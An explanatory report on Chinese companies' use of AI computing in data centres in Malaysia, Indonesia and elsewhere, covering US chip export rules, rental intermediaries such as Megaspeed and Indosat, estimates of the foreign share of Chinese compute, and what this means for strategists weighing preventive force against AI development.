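# Chinese AI computing in third-country data centres and what it means for the use of force

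## Why would it matter in a conflict that some Chinese AI computing is outside China?

Chinese technology companies do some of their artificial intelligence (AI) work on American-designed chips outside China, mainly in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. They often rent the chips remotely from the firms that own them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud firm $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance, also among China's largest technology companies, have trained language models in Southeast Asia.

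Some strategists have begun to ask whether a state might use force to stop a rival's progress in AI. If the rival is China, these arrangements complicate the question, because some of the hardware Chinese companies use is in countries that are not involved in the conflict. Attacking only the data centres in China would leave that hardware running, but attacking it too would mean using force on Malaysian or Indonesian soil, against a building that a local company may own and that may serve many other customers. How much this matters depends on the foreign share, meaning the fraction of the AI compute available to Chinese companies that is outside China.

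### Compute, training and inference

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, along with the servers and power those chips need. In training, the chips process a huge body of text or other data and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the data well. Training ends with a file that a company can copy to another country and run there. Inference is running the finished model for users. It continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and every answer uses chip time.

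A single chip would take too long to train a large model and often cannot hold one in its memory, so engineers divide the work among thousands of chips. Each chip does its portion of a step, and the chips must exchange results before the next step begins, so slow links leave chips idle. Inference is easier to spread across sites because a fairly small group of chips can answer each user's question independently of the others.

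US officials have paid attention to the links between chips as well as the chips themselves. When they restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, they also restricted any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips pass data to each other) or a combination of the two. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government said it was worried about such chips being used in a supercomputer in China.

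Scale matters for the same reason. Tan judges that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune (adjust) an existing frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run would take three months on 100,000 chips. It would take almost eleven years on 2,300 of the same chips. Tan gives no figure for what a frontier run needs, so this judgement is rough. Tan also points out that a developer could divide a training run among several data centres to hide its size. Still, a count of chips abroad means little without knowing how many of them can work on one job.

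### How chip controls pushed demand abroad

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. BIS gave its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the restrictions. It said that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted the chips partly to help it overtake the United States in military capability.

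Nvidia, the American company whose chips were the main concern, responded with versions for China that fell just under the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the sequence. The A800 and H800 were copies of restricted chips with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a test and added a limit on performance density, roughly the computing power for a given area of chip, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast memory and suited inference better than training.

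On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use (Nvidia 2025). By August BIS had approved sales again, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China, as Fortune (2025) reported. The government would collect a 25 per cent fee, according to Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy from presuming refusal to considering applications case by case, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP,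 the measure of computing power in US export rules) below 21,000. Shipments of a given chip to China could not exceed half of what its maker shipped to customers in the United States. Blackwell, the newer generation, remained excluded.

Chinese authorities responded by asking the large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times, a news site based in Hong Kong. By early 2026, a Chinese developer that wanted the best American hardware met resistance from both the American and Chinese governments if it tried to import it, and much less if it used hardware already installed abroad. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data centre company GDS, told Asia Times that a company that cannot bring the chips into China can send its data out, train the model abroad and bring the result home.

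Wojtaszek also sits on the board of DayOne, which operates data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, so this account comes from someone with a stake in the business. Chip controls also only partly explain the region's growth. Another operator told Asia Times that customers had come to prefer Singapore and its neighbours to Hong Kong, perhaps partly because new undersea cables now bypass the city. But the controls, unlike the cables, explain why a company in Shanghai would seek out Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

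### Smuggling, owning and renting

Smuggling means taking restricted chips into China without a licence, which is illegal under US law. It is a form of diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a destination or user that their licence or the rules do not allow. Because smuggled chips end up in China, they count towards its domestic computing rather than the foreign share.

To own servers abroad, a Chinese company, or more often a foreign subsidiary, buys the machines and installs them in its own building or in one where it rents space, power and cooling (colocation). In its 2023 revision, BIS closed most of this route for advanced chips by requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China (BIS 2022, updated to cover the later rules). The requirement was meant to stop Chinese firms from using subsidiaries to obtain chips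 they could not buy at home.

Exporters later became unsure whether BIS still enforced this requirement. BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, but allowed bona fide data centre operators to keep using what they already had. Under the January 2026 change, a Chinese company could ask for H200 chips in Shanghai and have its case considered on the merits, but its subsidiary in Singapore would still face a presumption of denial for the same chips. Asia Times nonetheless says Chinese firms can install their own server cabinets in Southeast Asia. Both accounts could be true if the servers hold weaker chips or predate the rule.

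When a company rents chips in a data centre, someone else keeps possession of them. The company, called the tenant, sends in data and instructions and takes out results. It usually does this by remote access, which means using the chips over a network, but it can also send people. Asia Times retells a Wall Street Journal report about four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre. They did not appear to have broken any law.

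These categories can overlap. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and also of using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, enforcement staff at BIS began to draw up two lists, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). One was of countries with black markets that move chips into China, and the other was of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. A country could be on both lists. A dealer might also divert chips to a data centre in a third country, whose operator then rents them to a Chinese tenant. Only the location of those chips matters when estimating what would survive an attack on China. Their legal status matters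 more to a government that wants the host country (the country where the data centre stands) to act against them.

### Why renting was long treated as lawful

US export law developed around goods, software and technical knowledge that cross borders. In January 2009 BIS (2009) answered a company's question about how the rules applied to cloud computing. The agency reasoned that a firm providing computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The service itself therefore lay outside the export regulations, and the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. However, a provider that sent the customer controlled software would be exporting that software. A provider also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

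This was a four-page reply to one company about storing data and running programs, written long before anyone rented thousands of chips to train a language model. In it, BIS warned that different facts might bring different obligations. Even so, cloud companies based their compliance on the reply for nearly twenty years, according to Wise (2026), a trade lawyer. When BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023, it asked for public comments on cloud providers but imposed no restrictions on them, as Covington (2023), a law firm, noted at the time.

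Tan thinks that BIS could already have attached conditions on remote use to its licences for chips bound for foreign data centres, and that it chose not to. Tan suggests three possible motives: rentals from American cloud companies give US intelligence agencies a view of what Chinese developers are doing, they earn money for American firms, and a threat to cut off access is no longer useful once carried out. Tan infers these motives from BIS's inaction, which may have more ordinary causes. The government did try once to limit Chinese use of computing in third countries, through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

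Congress also moved slowly. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips in the same way as exports, but the Senate had still not passed the bill in August. That month Stanciuc wrote that remote access was not illegal. BIS changed course only in November 2026, when it issued a rule requiring licences for data centres that give Chinese companies significant computing power. The rule also made claims about the legal status of past rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes those claims as contestable, so even the earlier rentals are more safely described as "treated as lawful" than as "lawful".

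### Two places to use force

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. It differs from an attack that responds to one already under way or imminent. Disabling a data centre because of what a model trained there might make possible in two or three years would be preventive, whatever means the attacker used.

Analysts debate whether AI could drive states to use force. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the prospect of AI that matches human abilities could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Others have proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, an idea examined in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and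 Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on resilience instead of trying to slow others down. These are working papers and think-tank publications, not statements of government policy.

If an attacker used force only inside China, Chinese companies would still be able to use at least the share of their AI compute that is abroad, provided that they could still connect to the chips and that the chips' owners and the host governments continued to let them. Those are big assumptions in wartime, since a host government or the United States might cut off access without using force.

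In the other case, the attacker also uses force on a host country's soil. That could reduce the surviving share further, but it would spread the conflict to a country that may be a neutral state, one that takes no part in an armed conflict between others. It might also damage the attacker's own side. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, by Tan's count, and a Chinese tenant's work may run on machines the tenant doesn't own.

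## How does a Chinese company use a data centre in another country?

A Chinese company that wants to use American chips in Malaysia needs land, electricity, a cooled building, servers and technicians, and it seldom provides all of these itself. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, puts colocation, in which customers rent space in a data centre run by another firm, at 84 per cent of data centre capacity in Southeast Asia. Companies built the other 16 per cent for their own use, compared with 48 per cent in the United States. So there are usually several firms between a Chinese developer and the chips it uses, and most of them have some power to stop the work.

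### The chain of parties

| Party | What it controls | Whose law binds it | Could it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The site, through a long lease | The host country's | Slowly, by ending the lease, perhaps through the courts |
| Power supplier | Electricity | The host country's | Yes, but usually for everyone in the building |
| Building operator | The halls, cooling and entry to the building | The host country's, and that of its own headquarters | Yes, by ending a lease or refusing entry |
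| Server owner | The machines and the accounts that give access to them | The host country's, its home country's, and US export rules if the chips are American | Yes, within minutes, by closing an account |
| Tenant | The data, the training program and the finished model | Its home country's, and the host country's if it works through a local subsidiary | Yes, but only its own job |
| Parent company | The money, the engineers and the decision about what to train | China's | Yes, by instructing its subsidiary |

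One firm can hold several of these roles. The landowner and the power supplier deal with the site as a whole, so a host government that wanted to remove one Chinese customer would probably approach the building operator or the server owner. The building operator knows who leases each hall, but not necessarily who is training a model there. The server owner can see which account is using which machines, but the name on the account may belong to a shell company.

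An operator may also break American law while obeying local law, because US export rules continue to apply to an American chip after its sale abroad and the host country may have no similar rule. In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said that Malaysian law did not treat AI servers as controlled goods and that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). A month later Malaysia began to require a permit to export or re-export high-performance American AI chips. The ministry said in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) that companies still need no permit to import them. Malaysia does not enforce another country's unilateral controls, but it expects companies to take them into account.

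Banks influence the chain from outside it. Data centre companies in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, by Garcia Herrero's count. In late November 2026 DayOne, a Singapore operator that hopes to sell shares in the United States, told its lenders that it was ending its contract with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company that leased 18 megawatts of its capacity. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) gives these details, citing Bloomberg. Washington had just blacklisted Speedmatrix. On the day DayOne began contacting lenders, Malaysia was preparing to advise operators not to host the blacklisted firms, as Tan Ai Leng (2026) reported in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*. An operator can evidently drop a customer without a court order, but it is hard to tell whether DayOne was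 responding mainly to Washington, Malaysia or its banks.

### Four kinds of arrangement

A large Chinese company can run its own data centre abroad. According to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026), Alibaba's cloud division opened two data centres in June 2026 in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, making this its largest infrastructure presence in Southeast Asia. Few outsiders can interfere with such a site, apart from the utility and the host government. But US chip rules apply most directly to this arrangement, because the company buying the servers has a Chinese parent. The site may therefore hold older or Chinese-made chips, or mostly serve ordinary business customers.

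A Chinese company using colocation for its own servers buys the machines and rents everything else. It decides who can log in, and it can move the machines when the lease ends. The United States has required a licence for advanced chips in this situation since 2023. When BIS restated the requirement in May 2026, Freifeld (2026), in *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, took the guidance as a sign that the best American chips may have been reaching Chinese AI firms' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia anyway.

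Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the licence problem by using an intermediary. A company without a Chinese parent buys the servers, puts them in a colocation building and rents them out, sometimes all to one Chinese customer. These intermediaries, known in the business as "neoclouds", often find the customer before they buy the hardware. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that secured customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. One investor put in $5 million after the fund's managers urged speed "before the rules tighten up".

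Ordinary cloud rental is more flexible. A provider owns many servers and rents time on them to many customers, who might use a few hundred chips for a week. In practice, cloud providers and intermediaries can be hard to tell apart. Tencent's Japanese supplier, Datasection, is a cloud provider, but Tencent has reportedly contracted for most of Datasection's first batch of Blackwell chips for three years, with options to extend, according to a news item on Webull.

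This difference affects any count of the foreign share. A cluster that an intermediary bought for one Chinese customer is fully available to that customer until the contract ends, while chips in a shared pool count only for the hours when a Chinese customer is using them.

### A training job from start to finish

The four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 were doing this kind of job. Huang and Lin, who first reported the trip in the Wall Street Journal, spoke to people involved in planning such trips but did not name the company.

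The work began in China. Before a training run, engineers typically remove errors and duplicates from the data, convert it into a form the chips can read quickly, and test the training program on a small scale. In this case, the engineers spent more than eight weeks on the data and the program because they knew large changes would be difficult once the data had left the country.

The company also needed a legal entity to sign for the servers. In July 2024 it had used the same data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began checking more strictly who was using their chips, and the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Huang and Lin cite a corporate registry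 document for this, but much of the rest of their account relies on unnamed people.

Four engineers each carried 15 hard drives into Malaysia, holding 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video in total. On a trip the year before, the company's engineers had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage, but this time they split them among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs. They loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight chips, as is common, they had about 2,400 chips, roughly as many as INF Tech used in Indonesia.

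Once the data is on the servers, the tenant's engineers can train the model remotely. They log in, start the program on all the machines and watch whether the model's errors keep falling. Little data crosses the border at this stage, mainly commands going in and measurements coming out. The data centre's technicians replace parts that fail.

The program also saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, so that a breakdown destroys hours of work instead of weeks. To resume training, engineers need both the weights and the running averages used to adjust them, so a checkpoint can be about seven times as large as the finished model. The finished model is small compared with the training data. At two bytes per weight, a model with 200 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes. The engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's weights.

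According to Huang and Lin, the engineers chose to fly because sending 80 terabytes of data over the internet could take months. At 100 megabits a second, those 640 trillion bits would take 6.4 million seconds, or 74 days, to send.

| Sustained speed of the line | 80 terabytes | 4.8 petabytes | 400 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 74 days | 12 years | 9 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 7.4 days | 15 months | 53 minutes |
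| 10 gigabits a second | 18 hours | 44 days | 5 minutes |

The figure of 4.8 petabytes comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, which assumed that each drive held 80 terabytes. This is probably a misreading, since the largest hard drives on sale at the time held less than half that much. If the total was 80 terabytes, each drive held about 1.3 terabytes, which is an ordinary amount.

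The transfer would have taken months only on a slow line. At a gigabit a second, it would have taken about a week, which is short compared with the eight weeks of preparation. A company that can rent 300 Nvidia servers can presumably pay for a gigabit line, but connections out of China often run below their nominal speed, and at a tenth of a gigabit a second the transfer would have taken months, as the engineers said. Flying 80 terabytes over in a day was equivalent to using a 7.4-gigabit-a-second line, not counting the time needed to copy the drives. But the new Malaysian entity and the divided luggage suggest that the company also wanted to avoid attention, and a week-long transfer to a data centre abroad may be easier to notice than a few suitcases.

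Either way, the company did not need the drives. If customs officers had stopped every suitcase, it could have sent the data over a network and probably lost a week or two. Sending the model back to China over a network would have been even easier. A full checkpoint of a 400-gigabyte model, at seven times the model's size, would take only about six hours to send at a gigabit a second. A tenant could send one to China every day, so if it lost the data centre, it would lose no more than a day or two of training. It would still need similar chips somewhere else to continue.

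Malaysia responded to the report by checking whether anyone had broken its laws. China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese firms to follow local law and opposed coercing other countries into restricting cooperation with China, Fortune reported.

### INF Tech and Indosat in Jakarta

INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that uses Blackwell chips in Indonesia, develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of how it got access to them. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California server maker. Aivres then found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. Once that contract was signed, Indosat bought 32 server racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips in all, for about $100 million. The racks were at Indosat's site in Jakarta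 by October 2025.

Indosat, an Indonesian company with foreign shareholders, owns the servers and runs the site. The Qatari company Ooredoo bought 65 per cent of Indosat in 2008. Indosat took its present form in 2022 through a $6 billion merger between Indosat Ooredoo and Hutchison Asia Telecom Group, according to Fortune's *Qatar Ooredoo, Nvidia, Nokia unveil multi-billion dollar AI compute platform* (2026). Damage to the servers would therefore be a loss for Indosat and its Qatari investors, while INF Tech, which did not buy the servers, would lose the use of them.

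In their statements to the Journal, the companies defended the deal and did not dispute that it had happened. INF Tech said it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said American and Chinese customers are subject to the same regulations. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received shipments. Lawyers considered the deal legal. Critics worried that the Chinese government can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with it, and noted that representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai had taken part in the negotiations. INF Tech's founder also heads the university's AI institute, but only INF Tech signed the contract.

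The ownership of Aivres is less clear. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that a third of Aivres's parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over military supercomputing. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), relying on the data firm WireScreen, calls Aivres Inspur's US subsidiary, which implies more control than a one-third stake would normally give. OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, calls it Inspur's renamed American subsidiary. Aivres does not publish its ownership. As an American company, it could buy from Nvidia without the licence Inspur would have needed. It also supplied servers in the Megaspeed and ByteDance cases.

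### Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Alibaba

Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road split off its operation in Singapore. China's central government and several local governments are among 7Road's owners. In early 2024 Megaspeed set up Speedmatrix in Malaysia. According to trade records that The New York Times examined, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia equipment in the year from June 2024, mostly from Aivres and worth nearly $2 billion in total.

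These purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. On paper, it belongs to a shell company owned by its Singaporean director. A human resources manager told The New York Times that most of the directors lived in China and most of the clients were Chinese. Both accounts can be true, because the licence requirement for such purchases then depended on where the buyer and its parent were headquartered, not on who its customers were.

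Alibaba's financial connection is well documented. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) found that on 18 June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Nine days later, Aivres sent Speedmatrix servers worth $25.4 million. Under the pledge, which is similar to a mortgage, Speedmatrix owned the equipment, but Apex had a claim on it if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still in force in November 2026.

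Reuters later obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. According to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), the largest include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an agreement to supply Apex with computing power. The 440 systems cost around $3.5 million each, slightly more than the racks in Jakarta. If they were also 72-chip racks, they would hold about 32,000 chips.

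But the $13.3 billion does not measure how many chips Megaspeed had. It includes deposits, loans and about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Some of the agreements run to 2028, and an approval does not prove delivery. Faisal's *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports a later New York Times analysis, which estimated that Megaspeed had bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and identified Alibaba as its main customer and financial backer.

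There is less evidence about who used the machines. The records that Reuters saw do not identify the end users or show whether Chinese firms had remote access. A caption in Tan Ai Leng's article cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. In May 2026 Culper Research, an American short-seller, alleged that Alibaba had channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, so its allegation would be weak evidence on its own, but the pledge and the deposits support it.

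A more serious allegation is that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. A BIS official who visited its Malaysian data centre in September 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, which can be a warning sign because some companies show inspectors equipment and then ship it elsewhere. US officials told The New York Times that they suspected diversion but had no conclusive evidence. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). That link does not prove that the chips came through Megaspeed, and the contract records show no hardware reaching China.

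Megaspeed says that it complies with all applicable laws and that Huang left in August 2025. Nvidia said in October 2025 that its staff had visited the sites several times and found no evidence of diversion. After the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex in November 2026, Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

The chips belong in the foreign share if Alibaba used them remotely, but not if Megaspeed sent them on to Shanghai. The public evidence is stronger for remote use, but it does not account for every shipment.

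### ByteDance, Bridge and DayOne

According to Garcia Herrero, Bridge and DayOne, two operators of data centre buildings, together hold 35 per cent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. Garcia Herrero classes both as China-linked mainly because of ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok.

The American private equity firm Bain Capital helped to establish Bridge in 2017. Bridge opened a facility in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022, and in 2025 it secured about $2.8 billion from international banks, including JPMorgan and Citigroup, according to Faisal. DayOne began as the international business of the Chinese company GDS. It also leased space to intermediaries, as its contract with Speedmatrix shows.

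A data centre operator can provide the hall, power and cooling while another company supplies the servers. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing about 36,000 chips in total. Aolani was buying the servers from Aivres, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). These figures describe a planned installation, so they don't show how many chips were already running. A lease to ByteDance also doesn't show that a hall is training models, since the company needs computing power to run TikTok too.

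Much of the money behind these businesses is American. According to a New York Times analysis that Faisal summarises, American banks, hedge funds and public pension managers had put almost $7.5 billion by the end of September 2026 into firms that have Chinese ties and build, supply or run the region's data centres. The investments were legal. The investors bought stakes in whole companies, which may have Western customers too, so the sum overstates what Americans have spent on computing for China. Garcia Herrero adds that US private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and are considering selling all four.

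Chinese lenders have put in more through ByteDance itself. According to Garcia Herrero, fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a loan to the company, reportedly to finance data centres in Southeast Asia. Their share was 64 per cent, which implies a total loan of about $29.5 billion. Bridge's backers include the California Public Employees' Retirement System and other US state pension funds, so American public employees have an indirect stake in a company that built a data centre for ByteDance.

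## How much Chinese AI computing is abroad, where is it, and how sure are the estimates?

Chinese companies could use roughly a million H100-equivalents of computing outside China in 2026, according to two separate estimates. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. The foreign share of Chinese computing is 22 or 23 per cent in one estimate and 36 per cent in the other, because analysts disagree about how much computing China has at home. Nobody outside the industry has counted the chips directly, so analysts add up those they can find in news reports, sales figures and customs records, then guess how many they have missed.

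### Estimates in chips

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, produced the lower figure. According to Garcia Herrero, IFP puts computing rented abroad at 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and possibly 32 per cent in 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article from October, gives the numbers behind these percentages.

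| IFP forecast, in H100e | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute available to China | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Part reached through foreign cloud services | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| Foreign share | 22% | 32% |

The difference between 22 and 23 per cent is probably due to rounding. IFP's total covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, so smuggled chips add to the total but not to the foreign part. ServerNews' account has no separate category for servers that Chinese companies own abroad. If IFP left them out, the true foreign share is somewhat higher, though US rules have restricted purchases of advanced chips for such servers since 2023.

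The 2027 figure is less certain. IFP published the forecast before the November 2026 rule, and expected computing abroad to nearly triple while computing at home grew by two-thirds. It also expected about 65 per cent of China's computing in 2027 to come from American-designed chips. If nearly all the rented chips are American, American designs would also supply about half the computing inside China. The 32 per cent therefore depends on US policies on both renting and selling chips to China, either of which could change. IFP used the forecast to argue for tighter limits on both.

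The higher figure comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article published no later than May 2026 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled or accessed remotely.

| Source of computing | Middle estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
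| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The middle estimates add up to about 2.8 million H100e, of which 36 per cent is abroad. If only the remote figure is wrong, the foreign share could be anywhere from 25 to 50 per cent.

ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate remote access, and calls the resulting estimate "the mother of all uncertainties". This method gives each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values, then draws one value from each range and adds them up, many thousands of times. ChinaTalk's ranges covered clusters that Chinese companies had built or commissioned abroad, along with data centres in Southeast Asia, other parts of Asia, Europe and the United States. The largest uncertainty was a cluster that the American company Oracle runs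 for ByteDance in Malaysia. ChinaTalk also multiplied the result by a factor for undiscovered computing, and any such factor is a guess.

A companion article at ChinaTalk estimated how much computing China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two writers worked separately and compared results only at the end. But the companion article's author admits to more guesswork and allows that both estimates could contain errors that happen to cancel out. The comparison checks only the total, so it gives little support to the estimated split between computing in China and computing abroad.

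IFP and ChinaTalk agree on the amount of computing abroad. Their estimates of the foreign share differ because IFP puts China's computing at home at 3.6 million H100e and ChinaTalk puts it at only 1.8 million. Timing explains some of the gap, since ChinaTalk counted chips mostly up to the end of 2025 and left out pending orders for Nvidia's H200, while IFP's figure is for 2026. Even so, both figures can be right only if China's computing at home doubled in about a year. If it grew more slowly, the foreign share is above IFP's 23 per cent. The agreement about computing abroad may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because IFP published later and could have used ChinaTalk's figure.

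Smuggling also affects the share, because every smuggled chip adds to the home total. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of about 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk used that median for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave 240,000 H100e. It raised the 2025 figure to 312,000 after news broke of a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

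*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the number of chips abroad stayed the same, using Epoch AI's low figure in ChinaTalk's calculation would raise the foreign share to 38 per cent, and the high figure would lower it to 26 per cent.

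*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a wider range. Its lower bound, 670,000 H100e, is the total of what journalists and companies have reported. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips that the main designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI developers use left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million that anyone could in principle rent.

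The 9 million figure measures how much computing is for rent worldwide, and King does not suggest that Chinese companies rent all of it. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound of 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. But press reports only cover deals that someone has found out about, so the true number is probably higher than that.

King also gives foreign computing as a percentage of what China has at home, rather than as a share of the total. The article says that renting could be increasing China's AI compute by over 60 per cent. A 60 per cent increase means 60 units abroad for every 100 at home, which is a foreign share of 37.5 per cent. King must also have used a smaller home total than ChinaTalk, because 670,000 H100e abroad, King's figure, would add only 37 per cent to ChinaTalk's home total of 1.8 million, for a foreign share of 27 per cent.

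### Why chips, megawatts and buildings give different answers

Measuring capacity in H100e ignores memory, which matters a great deal for inference. ChinaTalk divides a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of an H100, both at the low numerical precision common in AI work. China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100e because each has 15 per cent of an H100's peak speed. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference. The foreign share of China's inference capacity is therefore probably lower than the headline figure, and the foreign share of its training capacity is probably higher.

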